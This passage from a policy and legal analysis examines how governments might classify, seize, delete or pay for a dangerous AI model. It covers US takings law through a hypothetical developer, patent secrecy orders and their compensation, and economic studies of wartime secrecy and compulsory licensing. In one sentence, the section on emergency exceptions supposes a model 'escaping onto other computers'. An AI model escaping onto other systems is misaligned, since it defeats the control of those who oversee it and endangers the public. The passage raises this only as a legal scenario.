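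Britain's peacetime powers are narrower. Under a rule called Crown use, a government department can use a patented invention without the owner's consent and pay for it later. The patent office can also order secrecy, but only for inventions in a patent application. Neither power would apply to a model that its developer keeps as a trade secret. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers source code and algorithms, but only when someone acquires them or gains control over them, so it doesn't apply to a developer that keeps its model to itself.

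In 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take some control over Nexperia, a Netherlands-based chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, without changing its ownership. On September 30, the economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used before, because he feared that Nexperia's management would move its technology and production abroad. For up to a year, he could block the company from moving assets or intellectual property, or replacing senior staff. In a separate case, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and placed nearly all the shares under independent management.

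China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which finished a large share of its chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. The Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19. He had clear legal authority for a fast and limited intervention, but the company's most vulnerable operations were in another country. A government might face the same problem with an AI developer that has data centers abroad. The Dutch law is meant to keep goods available, so it would also be a poor basis for taking a model out of use.

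Chinese law gives officials broader authority. Its state secrets law covers science and technology as well as defense, and is not limited to information the government owns. Anyone who completes an invention in China must pass a secrecy review before applying for a patent abroad, or lose the right to a Chinese patent on it. China can also grant a patent and keep it secret, whereas American officials suspend a patent application while it is secret.

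On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers companies that deploy a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners who use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It would therefore establish in writing that ordinary hosted use is not an export, a question that Lutnick's letter left to the courts. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. This exemption suits Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open-source models, but it means the controls don't cover models that nobody can recall.

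### Authority and obstacles in US law

Most of the obstacles in the table are ones that Congress could remove. The constitutional limits on speech and property would remain.

| Instrument | Existing US authority | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Classification from creation | Atomic Energy Acts, for nuclear information only | Needs a new statute; for research papers, the presumption against prior restraint |
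| Ordinary classification | Executive order, for information the government owns, produces or controls | Does not reach a model a company built for itself |
| Secrecy order | Invention Secrecy Act, for patent applications | Needs a new trigger; an untested First Amendment challenge |
| Compulsory acquisition | No general power; narrow laws on military supplies and electronic devices | *Youngstown* without a statute; just compensation with one |
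| Negotiated purchase | Ordinary power to make contracts | Congress must provide the money |
| Limit on foreign access to a hosted model | Export Control Reform Act, if access counts as an export | Answering a prompt may not "release" technology |
| Limit on domestic access to a hosted model | Voluntary agreements only | Needs a new statute with a fair procedure |
| Ban on publishing weights | Export law, uncertain for weights not yet published | Needs a clearer statute; courts may treat weights as speech |

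## What the state would have to pay

If Congress let officials take or suppress Larkfield's model, the bill could be anything from nothing to about $2 billion. Because the Constitution requires payment for a taking, a judge would normally ask:

1. Are the model's weights property?
2. Did the state seize them or destroy all their value?
3. If it did neither, was its rule so harsh or unexpected that it amounts to a taking anyway?
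4. Does an exception for emergencies or dangerous property excuse the state from paying?

If Larkfield won on these points, it would still have to prove what the model was worth.

### Whether weights are property

Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had to send its research to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its products. The agency wanted to use the data when considering competitors' applications and to release some of it to the public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects such data as property if state law treats it as a trade secret.

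Larkfield's weights would probably qualify as a trade secret, because they give it an advantage over competitors and it keeps them on its own servers. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this property right, so a later ban on copying them would not take a trade secret from it.

Whether the government must pay to use a patent is less certain. Musser notes that a federal appeals court refused in 2006 to hear a constitutional claim over the government's use of a patent, and that the Supreme Court called patents "public franchises" in 2018. But in 2015 the Supreme Court quoted with approval an 1882 opinion that the government must pay for a patented invention just as it must for land.

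### Seizure and total loss

The Supreme Court case *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal program that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop without payment to keep the market orderly. The program required 47 percent of the crop in one year and 30 percent in the next. Marvin and Laura Horne turned away the government's trucks, and officials fined them about $680,000, including the value of the missing raisins. The Court ruled for the Hornes, saying the government must pay "when it takes your car, just as when it takes your home". The growers' right to a share of any profits from the raisins did not remove that duty.

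If officials took Larkfield's weights and made it delete its copies, *Horne* would almost certainly require payment. The answer is less clear if they only copied the weights and ran the model in secret. *Monsanto* supports Larkfield's claim to payment, because the Court reasoned that a trade secret loses its value once other people may use it. But the government would not be competing for Larkfield's customers, so the loss might be small.

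A regulation can also count as a taking if it destroys all of a property's value. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a ban on building on beachfront land. But the Court added that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make their property "economically worthless". In 1979 the Court had upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, even those acquired lawfully, partly because the owners could still keep and display them.

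Classifying a model is more like the eagle feather ban than like *Monsanto*. Monsanto feared that the government would reveal its secret, whereas classification keeps the secret but stops the owner from selling it. Larkfield would have to persuade a judge that being unable to sell a secret amounts to losing it, and the trade secret cases offer little support for that argument.

### The Penn Central test

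If the state has neither seized the property nor wiped out its value, judges use a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They consider how much money the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. The last factor is vague, but a rule that resembles a seizure is more likely to be a taking than one that spreads burdens across an industry.

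A large loss in property value often does not entitle the owner to compensation. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court let Los Angeles ban brickmaking in a residential area without paying a brickyard owner, who said the ban had cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000.

The decision in *Monsanto* depended on what the company could expect when it submitted its data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the pesticide law promised to keep trade secrets confidential, so disclosing data submitted in those years would be a taking that required fair payment. Monsanto had no such claim for data submitted earlier, when the law made no promise, or later, when the law told companies how the agency would use their data and they chose to apply anyway. Justice O'Connor disagreed about the earliest data, because another law already made it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets.

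Suppose Larkfield lends its weights to government testers who promise to use them only for testing. If an intelligence agency then used the weights for spying, Larkfield would have a strong claim to compensation. The claim would be much weaker if the law had stated, before Larkfield lent the weights, that agencies might use them this way.

Judges can agree on the result and still disagree about the test. Massachusetts passed a law that required tobacco companies to report the ingredients in each brand, and allowed the state to publish them if doing so "could" reduce health risks. A federal appeals court struck it down in *Philip Morris Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), with three judges taking different approaches:

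- Judge Juan Torruella weighed the *Penn Central* factors. He thought the companies' losses and expectations might not be enough on their own. What decided the case for him was that the state would destroy valuable secrets for a speculative benefit, when a narrower law might have worked as well.
- Judge Bruce Selya thought this weighing unnecessary. If a company reasonably expects its secret to stay secret, the government must pay for revealing it, whatever the public benefit.
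- Judge Kermit Lipez dissented. He agreed that publishing complete ingredient lists would almost certainly be a taking, but the state might publish only the harmful ingredients, so he would have waited to see what it did.

Under Torruella's approach, the state would do well in Larkfield's case if its tests showed a serious danger that filters couldn't block, and badly if it had only a general fear of AI. Selya's rule would help Larkfield if the state revealed its methods to competitors, but not if the state merely kept them secret.

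### Three ways to pay nothing

In December 1941, as Japanese troops approached Manila, the US Army destroyed several oil companies' terminals so the enemy couldn't use them. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) that the government didn't have to pay for the terminals. The law had long let officials pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading, and the Court applied the same reasoning to war.

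This exception would fit an order to delete Larkfield's weights while a foreign spy agency was stealing them or the model was escaping onto other computers. It would not fit a purchase that officials had planned for months. Musser lists emergencies among the possible defenses for AI regulation, but does not predict that courts would accept them.

Another exception rests on the old principle that nobody has a right to use property in a way that injures the community. In *Lucas*, the Supreme Court accepted that a state need not pay for banning something that existing property or nuisance law already prohibited. The state could use this argument to avoid paying Larkfield for a ban on selling attack tools to anonymous customers. The argument would be much weaker if the state banned a hospital from using the same model to repair its software, because that use injures nobody.

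Governments also ban dangerous goods without paying the owners. The US government did this with bump stocks, which let a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used them in a 2017 mass shooting, federal officials classified them as machine guns and told owners to destroy or surrender them. Some owners complied and then sued for compensation.

The Court of Federal Claims dismissed their case in 2019, reasoning that the government was protecting public safety and had not taken the devices for public use. An appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. According to Fed Circuit Blog's *Opinions & Orders, October 1, 2021* (2021), it held that the owners never had an established right to keep the devices, because federal law already restricted machine guns. Judge Evan Wallach preferred the public safety argument and worried that the majority's reasoning might give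 dangerous weapons the protections that courts had reserved mainly for land.

Then in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that bump stocks were not machine guns. The following May, the Court of Federal Claims let other owners' claims proceed, finding that they had adequately alleged a physical taking, according to Inverse Condemnation's *Allegation That Govt Ordered Destruction of Bump Stocks Pleaded Physical Takings Claim* (2025). An order against an AI model could face the same problem if it relied on a doubtful reading of export law. If a court later rejected that reading, the government could lose its best reason for not paying.

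For a planned policy, the state's best defense would be a clear ban that Congress passes before anyone trains the model, because the developer would know the limits before it invested. But early notice doesn't settle every case. In 2001, the Supreme Court held that a landowner can challenge a rule even if it was already in force when he acquired the land. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a state could put "an expiration date on the Takings Clause". If the state kept the model for its own use, none of the exceptions would help it much, and it would probably have to pay, as the Army did for the oil it used in Manila.

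### What inventors under secrecy orders have received

Inventors don't need to prove a constitutional taking to claim money for a patent secrecy order. Section 183 of the patent law, printed in the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, gives them a separate right to compensation:

1. The Patent Office tells the inventor that it would grant the patent if there were no secrecy order. The inventor can then file a claim, and has until six years after the patent is finally issued.
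2. The inventor asks the agency behind the order to pay for the damage it caused, for the government's use of the invention, or for both.
3. The agency can settle the whole claim. If the two sides can't agree, it may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair.
4. The inventor can sue for the rest.

So if the Air Force thought an invention was worth $100 million and the inventor wanted $200 million, the Air Force could pay up to $75 million and let a court decide how much of the remaining $125 million it owed.

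Few inventors have collected much compensation for secrecy orders. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a 1980 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". It counted 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, while the military's patent board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders. The department had denied ten claims and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. One claim became the subject of a special bill in Congress, and ten were still open.

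The two largest settlements it described went to big companies. International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million in 1961 for a radar invention, and a license worth up to $2.9 million more over 12 years. General Electric received about $1.3 million in 1977 for another radar invention, 32 years after its secrecy order ended. But the government had used both inventions, and the payments also covered patent infringement, so they are a poor guide to what the government would pay for a model it kept secret and didn't use.

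Inventors also struggle to prove what secrecy cost them. Conductron, a Michigan company, developed a radar-absorbing material and told the Air Force it would be ideal for some commercial uses. But the company couldn't tell most engineers that the material existed, so it had little chance to find out what they would pay. Defense agencies have argued that an inventor loses nothing if the government is the only possible customer and doesn't use the invention.

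More recent claims have met the same difficulty. The Indiana Lawyer's *Congratulations, your genius patent is now a military secret* describes how Jim Geer, a software company owner, asked for $5.6 million over a method of tracking stealth aircraft and got nothing. James Linick, an engineer, sued the Army for $2.5 million. The judge ruled against him because he had "not produced evidence of a valuable idea".

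In December 2015, the government paid $63,000 to settle a lawsuit by Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, two engineers in Detroit's water department. The Patent Office had ordered them in January 2009 to keep secret their design for confusing heat-seeking missiles by spraying liquid from an aircraft. According to their complaint, *Damnjanovic v. United States Department of the Air Force* (2014), they sought compensation in 2012 and the Air Force refused to pay anything. They argued that the law required them to prove a loss but barred them from approaching the customers who could have shown it. The Air Force lifted the order after they sued. A judge dismissed their free speech claim because the restriction had ended, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

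An AI company would have better evidence of its losses if it had already been selling its model. Anthropic could have used sales records to show what it lost when the June shutdown took Fable 5 off the market. If Larkfield had to stop before its first sale, it would be closer to Linick's position, though a large company could use earlier models and signed contracts as evidence.

### Awards for nuclear inventions

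Owners of the nuclear weapon patents that Congress canceled in 1946 could take their claims to a separate panel within the Atomic Energy Commission, the Patent Compensation Board. Under the 1954 Act, the commission had to consider how new, useful and important an invention was, and how much federal money had gone into it. It could also consider what the owner had spent developing it.

In 1953, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his Italian colleagues received $300,000, far less than they had sought, for a process that used slow neutrons to make materials radioactive. They had patented it before the war. In 1955, Glenn Seaborg and three other discoverers of plutonium shared $400,000. The wartime bomb project, which depended on both discoveries, had cost about $2 billion. These cases show that officials can put a price on an invention that has no open market. But the Atomic Energy Commission, which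 set the awards, was also the main customer, so it had a strong reason to keep the price low.

### Pricing Larkfield's model

Suppose Larkfield spent $1.2 billion on training its model. If it could sell access freely, it would make $250 million in profit in the first month, and its profit would fall by one-eighth each month as competitors caught up. Over the model's life, these profits would add up to $250 million ÷ 1/8, or $2 billion. If the law allowed sales only to approved defenders of hospitals and power grids, Larkfield would earn a tenth as much.

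| Basis for the price | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | Amount spent | $1.2 billion |
| Expected profit, if the state takes the model at launch | $250 million ÷ 1/8 | $2 billion |
| Expected profit, if the state takes it six months after launch | $2 billion × (7/8)⁶ | About $0.9 billion |
| Value if the law already limited sales to approved defenders | $2 billion × 1/10 | $0.2 billion |
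| Value if the law already banned all use | No lawful profit | Nothing |

Courts normally award the market value at the time of the taking, as the Supreme Court said in *Horne*. Expected profit is therefore the most natural basis for compensation, because a buyer would pay for future earnings. But the buyer would also lower its offer to account for the risk of lawsuits. If a buyer worth $50 billion thought there was a 1 percent chance that the model would cause a disaster and bankrupt it, it would offer about $0.5 billion less.

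Training cost is a weaker basis for compensation, since a company can spend a billion dollars on a model nobody wants. A judge might use training cost if there were no market for the model and no reliable forecast of its profits.

The last two rows show why the state would want to ban a model before buying it. Courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the planned taking, because otherwise officials could announce a seizure, wait for the price to collapse and then pay the lower price. But courts would probably take into account a fall caused by a genuine safety law that applied to every developer. If that law survived a separate takings challenge under *Penn Central*, the state could buy Larkfield's model for $0.2 billion or less.

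Payment can also take years. The Damnjanovics waited almost seven years from their secrecy order to their settlement, and Larkfield's model would be obsolete long before then. A court would still base compensation on the model's value on the day of the taking and should add interest, but a small company might not survive the wait.

### Buying one model or the whole company

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is 875 times the highest price in the table. Investors were paying for Anthropic's customers, its computing contracts and models it had not yet built. A state that bought the company to remove one dangerous model would have to pay for all of these too.

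Under US law, when the government takes a piece of property, it usually doesn't have to pay for the harm to the rest of the owner's business. But when the Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the government had to pay for the customers the company lost.

Senator Sanders's plan to take half of the largest AI companies' stock would avoid payment by calling the transfer a tax. The law professor Ilya Somin, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that the label makes no difference. If it did, Congress could take half of anyone's house by calling the seizure a tax. Stock is private property, and courts require payment even when the government takes much less than half of something. The Supreme Court once ruled that New York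 had taken a landlord's property by making her accept a small cable box on her roof. Somin also points out that Sanders openly wants control of the companies, whereas an ordinary tax only raises money.

The best reply is that Congress has very broad power to tax, and courts almost never treat a tax as a taking. The top rate of the federal estate tax was 77 percent for decades. Congress could describe the plan as a tax on doing business as a large AI company, which the company would pay by issuing new shares. Shareholders would keep their existing shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

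This reply would be fairly persuasive if companies could pay in cash or non-voting shares, but it is weak for the plan Sanders announced, because his fund would vote its shares and appoint board members. If a court ruled that the plan was a taking, the government would owe about $875 billion for Anthropic alone, at the company's first-day value. Removing the votes would make the plan easier to defend, but the fund could then not vote to stop a dangerous release. Somin thinks the Trump administration's use of pressure and subsidies to acquire stakes in companies such as Intel is less obviously unconstitutional.

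### What each instrument would probably cost

The estimates below apply these rules to Larkfield. They assume that Congress has authorized the action and that the model is worth $2 billion at launch.

| Instrument | Likely legal result | Payment to Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Classification from creation | Probably no taking if the law came before the model; uncertain for existing models | Nothing, or up to $2 billion |
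| Secrecy order | A claim for proven losses, if Congress copied section 183 | Little without sales records |
| Compulsory acquisition | A taking | About $2 billion, or less if valid safety laws already limited sales |
| Order to delete the weights | Probably a taking, unless there was an emergency or an earlier ban | Nothing, or up to $2 billion |
| Negotiated purchase | No taking, because Larkfield agrees | The agreed price |
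| Release restriction | *Penn Central* test; probably no taking if the danger is well documented | Usually nothing |

A release restriction would be safest for the state if it worked like pesticide registration, with developers accepting clear conditions in return for approval. In *Philip Morris*, Torruella objected that Massachusetts offered companies only permission to sell a legal product. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Horne*, but it distinguished raisins, which it called a healthy snack, from dangerous pesticides. A model that can attack power grids is more like the pesticides.

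### Building in arbitration

Musser advises lawmakers to give AI companies a way to claim compensation without first going to federal court. The Massachusetts tobacco law had no such process, and the court struck down the whole statute. The pesticide law sent disputes over the value of data to arbitration. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto's challenge to the arbitration rules was premature because no arbitrator had yet made an award, so Musser's claim that the Court "blessed" this system overstates the ruling.

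Even so, *Monsanto* supports Musser's advice. The Court said that judges should not block a taking authorized by Congress if the owner can sue for payment afterwards, and that companies had to go through arbitration before suing. Courts would be less likely to block an entire AI law if it had a similar process, and Musser expects they would be reluctant to second-guess an arbitrator's price.

For a dangerous model, the arbitrators would need the same clearances and independence as outside examiners. They would also need access to the developer's sales forecasts and the state's test results. Congress could also require the state to pay what it admits it owes at once, instead of letting it hold back a quarter of it as section 183 does. Larkfield could then keep paying its staff while the two sides argued over the rest.

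## What secrecy and compulsory acquisition do to innovation

Compensation for a suppressed model goes only to its owner. It doesn't help other companies and researchers who might have built on the work, or people who would have used the results. Economists have estimated some of these losses by studying inventions that the US government kept secret. They have also studied patents that the government opened to everyone without the owners' consent, which had nearly the opposite effect of secrecy.

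### The wartime secrecy orders

The largest body of evidence comes from the more than 11,000 secrecy orders that the US Patent Office issued during the Second World War. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used wartime agency records to identify 8,475 of the affected applications. The orders covered about one in 25 applications overall, but in each field's peak year, 71 percent of cryptography patents and 61 percent of radar patents were secret.

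Most of the orders ended together on November 30, 1945. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, mostly on nuclear energy. Gross could therefore compare long and short periods of secrecy, because an invention from 1940 could have spent five years in secret and one from 1945 only a few months. Gross measured the gap between secret and ordinary patents from the same field and year, then looked at how that gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. Simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would have been misleading, because officials picked the more important inventions to keep secret.

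Companies that received many secrecy orders in a field often stopped patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. The table shows how much less likely a company was to patent in a field if all its wartime applications there had been secret than if almost none had been.

| Companies | 1946–1950 | 1956–1960 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27 percentage points | 25 points |
| No wartime research contract | 40 points | 26 points |
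| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | 67 points | 40 points |
| With a wartime research contract | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Gross tested size and contracts separately, so the figures don't isolate small companies that also had no contract. But the pattern makes sense, because a contractor could still sell a secret invention to the military and ask permission to show it to suppliers. A small company with no government customer might have had nobody to sell to and no other line of research to turn to.

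Secrecy also seems to have delayed products from reaching the market. Du Pont, the largest US chemical manufacturer, received more secrecy orders than any other company in the industry. Gross searched its product catalogs for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogs, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no clear difference. However, Du Pont's catalogs can't show whether other companies sold something similar in the meantime.

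Economists usually measure follow-on invention, or later work that builds on an earlier invention, by counting how often later patents cite the original. Among companies without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than secret patents from 1940, which had stayed hidden much longer. The difference came from inventions made three or four years after the original. After that, inventors cited both groups about equally. Gross concludes that long secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on work, but that the ideas were not permanently forgotten.

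The orders also seem to have kept the technology out of public view. Gross tracked new words from secret patents, such as "radar" and "penicillin", and found that their use in other patents and in books jumped in 1945. Words from patents that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such jump in books. This is good evidence that little reached print, but the military was also classifying its own research, so the effect can't be attributed to the patent orders alone. The scarcity of published references also doesn't show that foreign spies had learned nothing.

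### Counting inventions that never appeared

The Second World War was an unusual time for research, so a study of peacetime secrecy orders is a useful check. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) began with 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been secret for a time. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the study examined the older public patents that each secret invention built on. If secrecy interrupts a line of research, these older patents should attract fewer citations.

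They matched patents at two levels to find a fair comparison. Suppose an inventor files a patent on an antenna in 1988, and the Patent Office keeps it secret until 1993. The first match is another antenna patent from 1988 that the office publishes as usual. The secret patent cites an older patent, A, from 1980, and its match cites another, B. The second match requires A and B to come from the same field and year and to have the same number of citations by 1988, say three each, so that they looked equally promising until then. If B gains five more citations by 1993 and A gains three, the shortfall is two citations, or 40 percent.

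The researchers kept only secrecy orders that lasted more than three years. The Patent Office typically took about two years to grant and publish any patent at the time, so a short order added little secrecy. This left 505 older patents that secret inventions had built on and 1,244 comparison patents. The patents in the first group received 41 percent fewer citations while the orders were in force. The estimated drop was 29 percent in a statistical model designed for counts.

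Publication did not lead to a burst of delayed work. Five years later, the total shortfall in citations had grown to 45 percent, or 33 percent in the count model. In those five years, the patents for the once-secret inventions gained a raw average of about 1.3 citations each, while the comparison patents gained 2.5.

Two further results make the finding more credible. Secrecy orders that lasted less than a year had no measurable effect, as expected if they hid nothing from other inventors. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also found fewer follow-on inventions when they searched for patents with similar text instead of counting citations. The losses were concentrated among inventors more than 500 kilometers away. People nearby may have learned enough from colleagues and shared problems to keep working without the published patent.

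### Taking rights in order to share them

During the First World War, Congress let US companies use enemy-owned patents, then let the government confiscate those patents. From 1919, the government licensed many of the German ones to American companies. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) studied 727 of the licensed patents, all in chemistry. American inventors then produced about 20 percent more patents in the affected fields than in other areas of chemistry. French inventors, who could not get the licenses, showed no such increase.

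The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, partly because a patent rarely contains everything a manufacturer needs to know. The German company BASF had omitted crucial details of its Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia from its patent application, and American companies took nearly a decade to copy the process. In a 1923 court case, a chemist trained at Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug by following a confiscated patent and failed. A government that seized a model's weights but didn't have its developers' help could have similar trouble building a successor.

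*Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) found that, despite the loss of their American rights, German inventors produced 28 percent more patents in the fields where the United States had licensed their work. Some of these were probably low-value patents meant to block competitors, but the increase was still 17 percent among patents that owners paid to renew for at least five years. Stronger competition may have pushed the Germans to invent more. They had also lost only their US patents, and could see the confiscation as punishment for a war rather than a permanent policy.

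In 1956, the Bell System, which dominated the American telephone industry, settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free, though it kept ownership of them. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) estimates that follow-on invention by others rose by 17 percent over the next five years, with a rise of 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 percent among large, older companies.

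Follow-on innovation did not increase in telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own factories, so competitors with free access to the technology had few customers. Bell did less follow-on work on its own patents, but this decline was smaller than the gains elsewhere. Watzinger and colleagues think Bell's response was limited because it was a regulated monopoly with a protected rate of return, which no AI developer has.

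### Taking rights in order to hide them

Secrecy and compulsory licensing both weaken an inventor's rights, but they do very different things for everyone else.

| Study | What the government did | Effect on other inventors | Effect on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | Kept wartime inventions secret | Less follow-on work after longer secrecy, except on contractors' patents | Many heavily affected companies left the field |
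| de Rassenfosse and colleagues | Kept inventions secret for more than three years | About 40 percent fewer citations to the work behind them | Not measured |
| Moser and Voena; Baten and colleagues | Licensed confiscated German patents | About 20 percent more US patents | 28 percent more German patents |
| Watzinger and colleagues | Made Bell license its patents for free | 17 percent more follow-on work | Less follow-on work by Bell |

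The percentages measure different things, so they can't be combined into a single gain or loss. But they suggest that a government should not use the success of compulsory licensing to defend buying a model and shelving it. Compulsory licensing let American chemists use the German patents, whereas nobody outside the government could use a shelved model, even if the government paid its developer generously.

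If the state bought Larkfield's model at full value, Larkfield would have money for its next project. Hospital software makers would still lose a tool for finding flaws, and other researchers would lose the chance to improve on it. A limited license for defenders would preserve some of these benefits. Giving everyone the weights would preserve more of them, but would also spread the danger that justified the purchase.

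### What the patent studies cannot show

A company that fears a secrecy order might keep inventing and stop applying for patents. Gross can't rule this out, but thinks real research probably fell, because the effect was greatest among small companies, and large ones would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets. In the peacetime study, citations also fell among companies with no Defense Department research contracts, which had less reason to expect a secrecy order.

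It is also unclear how much invention the country lost overall. The fields with the most wartime orders grew quickly both before and after the war. Researchers who left one problem may have done useful work on another, and there was no similar country without secrecy orders to compare it with. The licensing studies have a related weakness, because American companies chose which German patents to use and may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena checked this by looking at all the confiscated patents, licensed or not, and still found an increase.

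None of these studies separates useful inventions from harmful ones, which is their most important limitation. If a secret patent would have helped people build better missiles, 40 percent fewer successors might be what the government wanted. Supporters of AI secrecy can reasonably say the same about models that find ways to attack power grids.

But some harmless work probably disappeared too. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found that citations from technical fields in which no patent had received a secrecy order also fell, by a little more than a third of their average. An idea that officials hid because of its military uses may have been useful in a field they never considered. The same could happen with AI methods, since many have both dangerous and harmless uses.

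### How far the findings apply to AI

Leading AI developers already keep their most valuable methods secret and rarely depend on patents. The public would therefore lose less from an order to keep a training method secret than the patent studies suggest, because the developer probably would not have published it anyway. De Rassenfosse and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to secrecy that companies choose.

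But a company can profit from a trade secret by selling products that use it. Larkfield can keep its training recipe private and still charge hospitals to use the model. A government order that also stopped those sales would do much more damage than one that covered only the recipe. For a developer like Larkfield, the products missing from Du Pont's catalogs are a better guide to that damage than the missing patent citations.

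The citation studies are more relevant to universities and to developers that publish their methods or weights. These groups would otherwise make their work public, so a secrecy order would deprive other researchers of it. Such orders might also reduce informal exchange between more secretive companies, whose employees change jobs and talk to one another. A law that made these conversations a crime would go further than ordinary trade secret protection.

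The number of orders also matters. The wartime effects came mainly from companies with the highest share of secret applications. An occasional order against a single model would probably not drive a developer out of a field, but classifying all work from the moment it is created could, because every project would start out secret.

### Safety research and new companies

Safety researchers also build on other people's work, and many need access to a model to find its flaws, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. If the government made such a model secret, researchers far from the main AI companies might lose the most, as distant inventors did under the patent orders.

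Supporters of secrecy can reply that slower progress on dangerous abilities gives safety researchers more time. This is a good reply if a secrecy order hides a method for making models more capable and leaves safety findings public, but it is weaker if researchers need to understand that method to make models safe.

As a compromise, an AI law could let approved safety researchers and software makers exchange findings about a secret model, much as the government sometimes let the wartime contractors share inventions with trusted partners. The contractors' secret patents showed no measurable loss of later citations. But the contractors also had military funding and a guaranteed customer, so permission to share may not explain why they did better.

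Secrecy would probably burden new companies more than established ones. A large developer can pay for secure buildings and security clearances, and it already knows how to protect trade secrets. Gross suggests that established companies may even benefit from secrecy orders that keep competitors from learning about new technology. By contrast, start-ups gained most from the Bell settlement, which made the technology free to use. A secrecy law meant to restrain the most powerful AI developers could therefore protect them from competition.

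Government contracts would not protect every large company. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since its dispute with the company over military use. A company that loses both its sales to the public and its government customer would be more like the small wartime companies that gave up on a field.

### What investors have to expect

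Anthropic's 2026 share sale gives some idea of how investors think about these risks. In its prospectus, the company warned that restrictions like the June order could recur and cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also said that its views on safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (2026). Companies have a legal reason to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so these warnings are not forecasts.

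Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had already raised $141 billion and committed to roughly $800 billion in computing. An 18-day shutdown clearly did not deter most investment. But this is little evidence of how investors would respond to a law that let officials permanently shelve a model without paying for it, and nobody knows how much Anthropic would have been worth without the risk.

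Such a law would probably affect the least profitable projects first. Suppose Larkfield spends $1.2 billion training a model that should earn $2 billion, while a new company spends the same amount on a model that should earn $1.3 billion. Suppose also that investors think there is a 10 percent chance that the state will shelve either model before it earns anything.

| | Larkfield | New company |
|---|---|---|
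| Expected gain with no risk of shelving | $800 million | $100 million |
| Expected gain if the state pays nothing | $600 million | Loss of $30 million |
| Expected gain if the state repays the training cost | $720 million | $90 million |

Larkfield would go ahead in every case. The new company could raise money only if the state promised to pay for shelved models or if investors thought shelving was less likely. Repaying the training cost would be enough here, even though that is less than either model's expected earnings.

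Discouraging some investment would be desirable. If the law clearly described which abilities could lead to a shelving order, investors would have a reason to fund safer models. If the standard were secret, as the administration's testing threshold is, investors couldn't tell which projects were at risk and might demand a higher return from all of them. A public standard would protect useful investment better than a promise of payment alone and would give developers less reason to build something dangerous.

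### Whether developers would move abroad

When the US Patent Office asked in 2012 about secrecy orders to protect the economy, business and legal groups replied that such orders could discourage research or push it out of the US patent system. Anthropic gave a related warning in its prospectus, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), that stricter Western regulation could let competitors in less regulated places develop and expand faster. Anthropic has an interest in lighter rules, but it would also suffer much of the harm if this happened.

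The German chemical companies are a partial counterexample. They lost their American patents after the First World War, but they returned to the US market and were patenting there again in the 1920s. The market was apparently valuable enough to outweigh the risk of another confiscation. They might have decided differently if the United States had kept the power to take new inventions in peacetime.

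A large AI developer would find it hard to leave the United States quickly, because it would have to move its customers, staff and enormous computing contracts. A founder who hasn't yet hired anyone or rented a data center can choose another country much more easily. Official figures might not show this loss, because a company that starts in London or Singapore isn't counted as one that left California. The US government would also have less control over any dangerous model that the company later built.

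## How long a dangerous capability could be kept secret

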